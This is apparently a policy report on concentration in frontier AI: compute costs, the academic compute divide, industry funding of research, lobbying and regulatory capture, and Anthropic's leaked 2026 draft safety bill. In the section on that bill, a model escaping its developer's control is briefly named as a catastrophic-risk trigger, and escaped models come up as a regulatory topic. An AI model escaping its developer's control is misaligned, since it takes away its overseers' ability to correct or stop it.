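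These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that progress at the frontier has levelled off. Varoquaux and colleagues' narrower claim still holds, because a hospital that wants to outline a kidney gains nothing from a model that can prove theorems. But neither result separates the effect of scale from that of better methods.

A rough calculation suggests that scale and better methods both matter. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. If the estimate that Kembery cited still holds, better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every 8.4 months, equivalent to another 1.4 doublings a year. Scale would then account for about 60% of the combined growth and methods for about 40%. The efficiency estimate has wide error bars and is based on training language models to a given standard, so it may not apply well to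 newer techniques such as reinforcement learning on long tasks.

The division is also somewhat artificial, because developers find better methods by running experiments. Denain and Wu found that this work cost OpenAI several times as much as its final training runs. A company with few chips can copy a published method but will find it harder to discover the next one. The critics could reply that universities would discover more if they had some of that compute.

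### Competitors a few months behind

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body of large technology firms, argues that competition in AI is lively. Its members would benefit if regulators believed this, but other developers catch up with the leaders quickly, which is good evidence for the claim.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model in September trailed the leading closed model by three points on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. The top four models on the index were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open technology, used METR's data to estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Epoch AI's index puts the lag at about four months. The average price of a token on Vercel's gateway also fell by 23.2% in August.

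A four-month lead is short for an industry that supposedly tends towards monopoly. A developer that spends billions of dollars on a model has only four months before customers can get the same abilities elsewhere for less.

However, the same lag can be worth more when progress speeds up. Mozilla calculated that the closed models' lead let them handle tasks 1.74 times as long, which corresponds to a doubling time of 5.5 months. If METR's newer figure of 3.6 months is right and the lag is still 4.4 months, the ratio is 2^(4.4/3.6), or about 2.3. When closed models could manage 27-hour tasks, open ones could then manage tasks of about 12 hours. The difference is irrelevant for writing a short report, but a customer who wants to hand over several days of work might pay a lot for it.

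People who use open-weight models also remain dependent on other companies in some ways. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. Outsiders can run and adapt these models but would struggle to rebuild them, so they rely on the developer to publish the next one. They also need chips to run the models, and most will rent those chips from a cloud company.

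All this is evidence of competition among models, and it counts against the critics' stronger claim that a few developers control what everyone can use. It has little bearing on who owns the hardware. In *Who Wins AI?* (2026), Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, argues that competition among models and concentrated ownership of hardware could coexist for a long time. He builds four scenarios from two uncertainties: how interchangeable models become, and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

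In "Generic AI", models are cheap to build and much alike, like off-patent medicines, and most of the profit goes to companies that make applications. In "Brent Crude AI", named after a grade of oil, models are interchangeable but so expensive to produce that only a few very large companies can make them. "Specialized Frontiers" has many leaders in separate fields, each with its own data and industrial partners. In "Big AI", each new generation costs more than the last and is clearly better, so the largest technology companies dominate the market. Gahntz thinks that only Big AI would justify the current valuations of frontier developers.

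The evidence from 2026 points to high costs, which leaves Brent Crude AI and Big AI as the closest fits among Gahntz's four scenarios. Falling prices and the four-month lag support Brent Crude AI. Anthropic's quarterly revenue supports Big AI, since it grew from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion within a year while cheaper models were available. The market may also be splitting, with customers using interchangeable models for routine work and paying a premium for the hardest tasks. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for the capacity they have ordered could depend on which outcome prevails. The owners of chips and data centres have less at stake, because Gahntz expects them to do well in all four scenarios.

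## Whether control of compute sets the research agenda

Companies that own most of the hardware may also influence what scientists study. Critics make three claims about this influence, some better supported than others. The first is that researchers outside the large companies may have been pushed out of topics that need a lot of compute. The second is that those who stay may depend on the companies for models and money. The third is that researchers may avoid questions whose answers would embarrass the companies. This avoidance would do the most damage because the missing research would be hard to notice.

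### Who publishes, and on which topics

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) call the gap in computing resources between large firms and universities the "compute divide." They asked whether deep learning, the use of large neural networks that AlexNet made popular, had changed who publishes. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten covered AI, and the rest covered other subjects, such as software engineering.

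Ahmed and Wahed treated AlexNet's victory in 2012 as a natural experiment. Few people had expected graphics chips to make neural networks so effective, so firms and universities could not have prepared. To measure the effect, Ahmed and Wahed had to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off.

Ahmed and Wahed did this with a synthetic control. The basic method finds a weighted mix of non-AI conferences that matched an AI conference's count of papers from technology firms before 2012, then follows the same mix after 2012. If the mix implies 30 such papers in a later year and the AI conference has 74, the estimated effect is 44 papers. They used a generalised version, which estimates the trends that conferences share and how closely each AI conference had followed them.

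The table shows the average effect they found for each AI conference in each year after the breakthrough.

| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4 (not statistically significant) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | about 0 (not statistically significant) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
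| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

Universities in the lowest group together averaged only 22 papers per conference, so their loss was about a quarter of their output. Firms gained mainly through partnerships with universities. Papers by firms alone rose by 8 per conference a year, while papers they wrote with universities rose by 41. The firms' extra joint papers were six times as likely to involve a top-50 university as one ranked 301 to 500. As a check, Ahmed and Wahed ran the same analysis on software engineering conferences, and then on AI conferences with an imaginary breakthrough in 2009, and found no effect in either case.

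The losses are relative to what the method predicts for a conference of the same size, and AI conferences were growing quickly. A lower-ranked university could have published more AI papers than before and still have fallen short of the prediction. The design also measures the effect of deep learning as a whole, which made compute, large datasets and experienced staff more valuable, and large firms could afford all three.

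In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) took a database of 650 notable models and picked out those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Universities built around 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2021, teams with industry authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reported hardware five times as powerful as that of academic teams.

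Besiroglu and colleagues checked whether academics had left particular topics by searching the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers in 25 subfields for words such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale". Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in the use of these words in a subfield was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.8%.

Some of that fall may come from collaboration, because a paper leaves the academic-only count when an academic adds one Google employee as a co-author, even if the subject stays the same. Universities are more clearly excluded from building large models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one.

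Ahmed and Wahed wrote a 2023 article in *Science* with Neil Thompson of MIT. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes industry's increasing dominance in computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. According to the *Science* article, industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs at North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020.

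Industry has continued to dominate model-building. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 95 notable models in 2025, of which companies made 87 and universities made one. But universities still produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, against 11.5% from industry. The number of industry papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. The six apparently exclude joint papers, since Google alone contributed to seven. Companies may also be leaving more of their best work unpublished.

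Academics still study large models. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that papers on foundation models grew from 2% of those accepted at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Academics led about three-quarters of the 6,517 papers reviewed, and the median accepted paper used four GPUs. But only 13.3% of the papers dealt with pre-training, which used significantly more GPUs than other work. Nearly all the rest adapted finished models or studied how they run. Limited access to compute therefore seems to affect which stages of development academics can study more than whether they can study large models at all.

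### Whether researchers feel short of compute

The best evidence that the compute divide matters less than critics think is a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. About two-thirds of those who completed it worked in universities.

Among survey respondents, 90% said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

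In a survey reported by Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), academics and industry researchers said they used similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most compute-intensive projects and were about equally worried about future access. CSET adds in its own report that most academics did not cite compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry.

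Heavy users of compute worried more than others about future access, and the academics among them worried most. Academics in general were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

The survey has some weaknesses. Gelles and colleagues drew on a list of about 31,000 researchers, so if they invited everyone on it, fewer than 2% replied. The survey also ended before the release of ChatGPT, which drew many more researchers to large language models. Finally, measuring compute in GPU-hours doesn't account for chip speed. Nvidia's A100 can do up to 2.5 times as much work in an hour as the older V100, so academics could match industry's GPU-hours with much less computing. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used slower chips.

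People who lack compute may choose questions that do not need it, which could reconcile the survey with the publication data. Gelles and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why heavy users worry more. One respondent, who would have liked more compute, wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

Suppose that 40 out of 100 researchers want to train large models, but only ten can get enough compute. The other 30 switch to questions that need less compute. In a later survey, all 100 have projects that suit the computers they can use, so few feel constrained. The critics are still right that compute has changed what the group studies, because 30 of them would otherwise be training large models.

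Whether that is a loss depends on what the 30 do instead. The same respondent thought there were several lifetimes' worth of projects that needed little compute. Some of the 30 may do better work than they would have on large models, and the field may benefit from the variety. But fewer independent people would be studying how large models learn.

The survey offers some evidence that a lack of compute redirects research. In it, 76% of respondents said they had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they lacked compute, while 43% said they had never rejected one for that reason. Allocating computing time by lottery would be a better test, because if the winners moved to different topics from the losers, compute must have influenced their choices.

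Selection also limits a newer piece of counter-evidence. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported usable hardware details, the 20% with the most computing capability each year had 84 to 90% of the total capability but only 27 to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of just 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank.

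That rank compares papers on the same topic in the same year. It suggests that researchers with modest hardware can do influential work within a topic, but it cannot measure what they lose by staying out of topics that require expensive hardware. Chen and colleagues found that papers on AI agents, code models and language modelling used the most powerful hardware, while papers on syntax and sentiment analysis used much less powerful hardware.

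Researchers with small budgets may also lose the option of choosing questions that need little computing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that output increasingly depends on how much computing a researcher can buy for AI agents. Two equally able people with different budgets would produce unequal bodies of work, and hiring committees would attribute the difference to ability. This could extend the compute divide to theoretical work that once needed hardly any computing. Falling prices have so far let a given budget buy better results every year, but they also let richer rivals buy more.

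### Working on models that companies release

Academics who can't train a large model can study one that a company has released. Google published BERT, a language model, in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 papers at NeurIPS in 2019 that studied BERT or its close relatives, and 65 in 2021. In the papers that Hao and colleagues reviewed, the most common models were Meta's Llama, whose weights researchers can download, followed by OpenAI's GPT models, most of which they can use only through OpenAI.

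A laboratory's dependence on an AI company varies with how it gets access to the company's model. One that has downloaded Llama can keep using that version even if Meta never releases another, but one that studies GPT through OpenAI's service may be unable to repeat its experiment if OpenAI changes or withdraws the model.

Researchers cannot answer some questions about a model with its weights alone. A university team can test whether a model associates nurses with women and try to correct the association. To find out which documents led to it, the team would ideally remove them from the training data and retrain the model. That requires the data, the training code and a great deal of compute. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

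Companies are also less open in their published research. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models. Academic-only teams released their code for 81% of their papers, and the statistical model implies a rate of about 49% for industry-only teams. With so few papers, the size of the gap is uncertain.

Companies benefit from releasing models because outsiders test and improve them for free. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that a release can also draw researchers towards topics that interest the company. But a free model is a large subsidy to universities. Without BERT and Llama, many academics would have had no comparable model to study, so dependence on companies has probably both shaped and widened the range of questions they can ask.

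In social media research, companies can run experiments that outside scientists cannot. Academics normally need approval from an ethics board before they experiment on people, but *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that journals routinely waive this requirement for research from industry. Companies can therefore publish experiments that independent scientists could not ethically replicate.

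### Questions that companies may not welcome

Much of the argument about unwelcome questions rests on a comparison with tobacco. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts how cigarette companies set up a council that gave hundreds of millions of dollars to independent researchers. The people who controlled the money, usually lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and preferred to fund work that blamed lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds. The public learned the motive for this funding only in 1998, when lawsuits brought out internal documents.

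Nobody has a comparable set of documents from the technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that these companies intend to influence academics, but argue that funding distorts research whether or not anyone intends it.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and found enough funding information for 149. Of those, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, the figure was 19 out of 33 (58%), and it rose to 32 out of 33 when past jobs and funding for graduate study were included.

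The share was also 58% among all AI professors (48 of 83), so it doesn't suggest that companies favour ethics researchers. Funding information was missing for the other 118 professors, so the true share for the whole group could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. These are also elite universities, which Abdalla and Abdalla say may not be typical.

Counting papers gives a much lower figure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that large technology companies funded about 10% of papers on average. Industry's share of papers at leading AI conferences rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Both results can be right, because a professor with one small company grant in 2008 counts as funded in the first study, but perhaps only one or two of that professor's papers would count in the second.

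Neither figure shows what effect the money had. There is some evidence that companies' research covers different topics. In their *Science* article, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson cite work by Klinger and two colleagues, who found that private-sector researchers specialised in data- and compute-intensive deep learning at the expense of other methods, ethical and social questions, and applications in areas such as health.

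*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds a similar bias in the topics of research with industry ties. Half of the prominent papers it examined had such ties, but only one in five disclosed any. When reviewers' and editors' ties are also counted, only one in five papers appeared to be independent of industry.

Even a clear difference in topics does not prove that companies changed what anyone chose to study, since companies may hire and fund people who already work on topics of interest to the company. That would still affect the field, because those people could do more research and train more students, but nobody would have dropped a question under pressure.

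There is even less evidence that funding changes researchers' conclusions. Showing this would require comparing how funded and independent researchers answer the same question, such as whether a particular hiring tool discriminates. None of these studies does that for AI, so the case relies mostly on individual incidents.

The clearest examples of companies influencing research involve their own employees. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Besiroglu and colleagues cite reports that the Google researcher Timnit Gebru lost her job over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned.

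Company money does not silence all criticism, although it could still make some people more cautious. While Gebru worked at Microsoft, she and the academic Joy Buolamwini documented racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition systems. Google sponsored each of the first three years of FAccT, the conference where Varoquaux and colleagues later presented their critique of the pursuit of scale.

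A company has much more direct power over its staff than over a professor it funds. The number of PhD graduates who move into industry may therefore matter more than research funding. If most new specialists take jobs where an employer can stop publication, fewer people with the necessary skills are free to publish unfavorable findings.

### Proposed changes to research norms

*The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that researchers should study unequal access to compute as a problem in its own right. It proposes three norms for conferences, funders and developers: benchmark tracks for work that uses little compute, required comparisons with lightweight methods, and standard reporting of compute and energy. It also argues that cheaper hardware and occasional cloud credits will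 not solve the problem on their own.

Separate benchmark tracks would help researchers whose papers reviewers now reject for lacking large experiments. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) similarly argues for accepting modest experiments that clearly isolate a mechanism. Neither change would help researchers with questions about the largest models, because small experiments may not show how those models behave.

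Requiring lightweight comparisons would show readers whether a result needed scale. Standard reporting would improve the evidence on the compute divide. Only 38.5% of the papers that Chen and colleagues examined gave both the type and number of GPUs. In 140 cases, Hao and colleagues compared a paper with its authors' own account. In 46% of these cases, the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, partly because they had left some experiments out of the paper.

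None of the three norms deals with company funding. Journals already ask authors to declare competing interests, but *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes several papers whose authors disclosed industry money and still declared no competing interests. Abdalla and Abdalla consider disclosure too weak and would sharply reduce financial ties between companies and researchers. They accept that critical work is almost impossible without access to the companies' systems, so they would also require companies by law to open those systems to academics they do not fund.

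## Whether the leading firms shape AI policy

A law that gave independent academics access to companies' systems, as Abdalla and Abdalla want, would have to pass legislatures that those companies lobby. People often confuse lobbying with regulatory capture, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a company that talks a regulator out of a bad rule has influence but has not captured the regulator. A bad law that no company asked for is not capture either.

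Some definitions of capture are much looser. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that standard, nearly every government is captured to some degree, so the definition does little to distinguish harmful influence from ordinary influence.

### Lobbying and campaign money

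American companies must disclose their spending on federal lobbying. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). In the third quarter, Meta spent $5.9 million, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

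These sums are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $3.53 million of revenue in less than half an hour. Many smaller companies could afford to lobby on that scale but have less reason to. If a favourable rule is worth $100 million to an industry and takes $5 million of lobbying to win, a firm with 30% of the market gains $30 million and would willingly pay the full $5 million. If a hundred equal firms share the market, each gains $1 million and would rather let the others pay.

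Companies and their executives spend far more on elections than on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, together with a few rich individuals, gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Some of these groups are super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not give the money to candidates. Others do not disclose their donors. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts federal lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million in the first quarter of 2026.

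The $180 million supported different causes. Among the donors were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture-capital firm promised in 2023 to oppose candidates who "aim to kill America's advanced technological future". Anthropic, another donor, has repeatedly asked for federal safety rules. Because the total combines these donations, it is a poor measure of how hard the industry pushes in any one direction, though it is a good measure of how much the industry cares about regulation.

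### Expertise and access

Lawmakers who do not understand a technology turn to people who do, and in AI many of those people work for the companies that the lawmakers want to regulate. Universities now build almost no notable models, so few outsiders have first-hand experience of building them.

In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Shaw (2026) reports that a dozen congressional aides travelled to Austin, Texas, at the industry's expense. Some worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' task force on AI. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws with a federal one.

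Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. In Washington, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI that year. Companies also hire people who know the lawmakers. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI, though nobody has shown that the hire was the reason.

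Some of this expertise is useful. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical knowledge are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme regulations. This may be because industry-funded advisers softened the rules, or because the extreme versions would not have worked. The same staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they have more data than anyone else, which puts lawmakers who accept those terms at a serious disadvantage from the start.

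### The appeal to national strength

Companies also argue that regulating them would hand victory to China. This argument is more persuasive in a concentrated industry, because a government that relies on five frontier developers for its lead has reason to worry about slowing any of them.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles for such arguments. Two researchers labelled each article using a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture", settled their disagreements, and found 249 instances. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), that it is red tape (15), and that the national interest requires light regulation.

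The study is better evidence of how people argue about regulation than of how often capture happens, which Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure. Their list of mechanisms includes breaking existing laws, so an article about a company that violated copyright could count even if no regulator had changed a rule. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Before discussion, the two labellers had no mechanism in common for 35 of the 100 articles.

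### Interviews with policy experts

Much of what companies do to influence policy leaves no public record, so Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who had watched it happen. The interviewees were mostly American academics, researchers and think-tank staff, but they included one current and one former congressional staffer and four people from Europe. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

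| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts about models | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

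Companies can set the policy agenda without asking lawmakers for anything, because lawmakers may treat a developer's published safety policy as the starting point for a law. Only four interviewees called donations important at the time. One other expected them to become important, and the $180 million in donations in 2026 supports that prediction.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Most feared capture would lead to weak rules or none. In the classic theory, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established firms by contrast seek strict rules to keep competitors out. Only three of the experts discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors. One of the three thought developers were not yet trying this because they had not turned their models into successful businesses. That reason no longer applies to a company that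 earns as much as Anthropic.

The sample was small and not random, and the counts show which channels experts noticed, not how much each one changed policy. The interviews also predate most of the laws that companies now fight over.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government and civil society, and funding academics, think tanks and auditors independently of the companies. They also want tighter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government, more disclosure of meetings and gifts, and procedural safeguards such as independent review of rules. Most interviewees doubted that disclosure would be enough, and many thought little could be done about officials' deference to famous executives. Some of the remedies have drawbacks. For example, a government that bars people from moving between industry and public office shuts out some of the expertise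 it lacks.

One European interviewee said outsiders most need access before anyone has drafted a proposal, because the first draft largely determines the shape of the law. Anthropic supplied such a draft in the autumn of 2026.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a major AI safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities.

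Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would require developers to have independent evaluators check their models and practices for catastrophic risk. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

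The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports the same thresholds. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model.

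Anthropic's draft bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would override. The FRONTIER Act would override much the same laws, but Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

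Safety advocates also objected that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would hold them to standards and licensing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

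The Commerce Department would also have no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules as AI improved. But Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's proposals as a bill and that the draft did not include everything it hoped would become law. He said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the thresholds came from California law but that it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt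 a model could be abused, but agreed that the bar for using that power must not be so high that nobody ever uses it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects Cimino's comparison with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. He argues that those dangers are limited, so a court can weigh harms against benefits, but a mistake with a frontier model might be irreversible. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards, as it had in effect already done with Anthropic's Fable 5. He recognises that officials could abuse this power, but concludes that Anthropic put its business interests first.

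Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 gives it a reason to want court protection that is unrelated to weakening safety. The company also has an obvious commercial interest in that protection, and it is impossible to tell from the draft which mattered more. Either way, Anthropic's access did not get it what it wanted. Within days of the leak, it had promised to change the text. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, again asked Congress to regulate frontier developers, his proposals were received coldly outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

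### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Other critics think Anthropic wants too much regulation. David Sacks, an investor President Trump appointed as his AI adviser, accuses the company of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he calls this regulatory capture. A leaked draft executive order, described in *Here’s the draft Trump executive order on AI*, blamed a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for state laws such as California's.

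The economic logic is sound. Complying with a rule takes lawyers, tests and reports, which are partly a fixed cost, like training. If compliance costs $50 million per generation of models, a developer that already spends $5 billion on each generation spends 1% more, while one that spends $50 million sees its spending double. If spending doubles for every firm in the smaller developer's part of the market, the fixed-cost model implies that this part can support only half as many firms.

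The cost of computing already keeps the number of frontier developers small, so safety rules would do little to reduce it further. One of the experts in the interview study said that regulatory barriers hardly matter beside "billion-dollar training runs". The rules could do much more damage to the companies a few months behind, whose cheap models hold down the leaders' prices. Some requirements would exclude certain rivals however much they spent on compliance. For example, developers that publish open weights could not comply with a law requiring every developer to be able to shut down its model.

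Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small developers. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that adapts someone else's model for hospitals would normally fall well below both limits.

Lobbyists can also seek exemptions from regulation. Two of the experts described how Cédric O, a former French minister who had co-founded the start-up Mistral, lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Mistral was challenging the incumbents, so the episode fits neither Stigler's theory nor a simple account of the largest firms shaping policy.

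Several large AI companies have opposed safety rules, which counts against the claim that such rules greatly benefit them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models, and the governor vetoed it. Google and Nvidia were among the companies seeking to override state laws when they met congressional aides in Austin. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

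Anthropic has often taken a different side. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Amodei called a Republican proposal to ban state AI regulation for ten years "too blunt". He asked for a federal transparency standard instead. The company endorsed SB 53 later that year. Its 2026 draft would have overridden that law, though Cimino says Anthropic has held since 2024 that Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The critics complain that the draft did not contain one.

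A company can still gain from a rule that its large rivals oppose. The former congressional staffer suggested that big companies may want the law to require what they already do, because complying costs them little and competitors are forced to catch up. This is a more plausible motive for Anthropic than shutting out start-ups. But the leaked draft is an odd way to pursue either aim, since evaluators competing to be cheap and undemanding would burden hardly any companies.

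### Evidence that would establish capture

The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. People who disagree about what the public interest requires will also disagree about whether a particular law goes against it. Sacks sees strict rules as a sign of capture, while Calvin's allies see lax rules as a sign of business influence, and both can cite the same company as an example. Wei and colleagues add that companies sometimes accuse others of capture when it suits them.

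It is easier to establish whether companies changed a policy, because researchers can compare successive drafts of a law with what companies asked for in between. The best evidence of this kind comes from Europe. Birhane and colleagues cite documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group concluded that years of pressure had reduced safety obligations and won exemptions for some of the companies' main AI products. Birhane and colleagues also report that successive drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose AI weakened its protections until those for human rights became optional. Industry took part in the drafting, but governments had their own reasons to want lighter rules, including the hope of attracting AI companies, so researchers cannot tell from the drafts alone how much the lobbying mattered.

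Disagreements between companies could help separate these causes. If legislators repeatedly sided with whichever companies had spent the most, even against the advice of independent experts, that would be good evidence of influence. It would also be good evidence if Anthropic's court procedure appeared in the final FRONTIER Act. To show capture, a critic would also need evidence that the procedure hurt the public, for example by preventing the Commerce Department from stopping a model it had good reason to think was dangerous.

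## Whether having few developers has brought coordination and oversight

If a small field is easier to coordinate and oversee, the few companies at the frontier should have reached some agreement by now, and governments should have begun some supervision. Both happened to a degree in 2026. But a small field can make an agreement possible without giving anyone a reason to keep it. For each attempt, the questions are whether it worked and whether it would have gone differently with fifty companies instead of five.

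### Early promises

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The members share safety research, good practice and information about threats, but the forum does not limit what they build.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published such frameworks.

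The Seoul signatories included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and most signatories were not at the frontier, so their commitments are weak evidence that coordination requires having few developers. The commitments were easy to make because each company set its own thresholds and could keep its commitments regardless of what the others did. Letting companies set their own thresholds also left each one to judge its own compliance.

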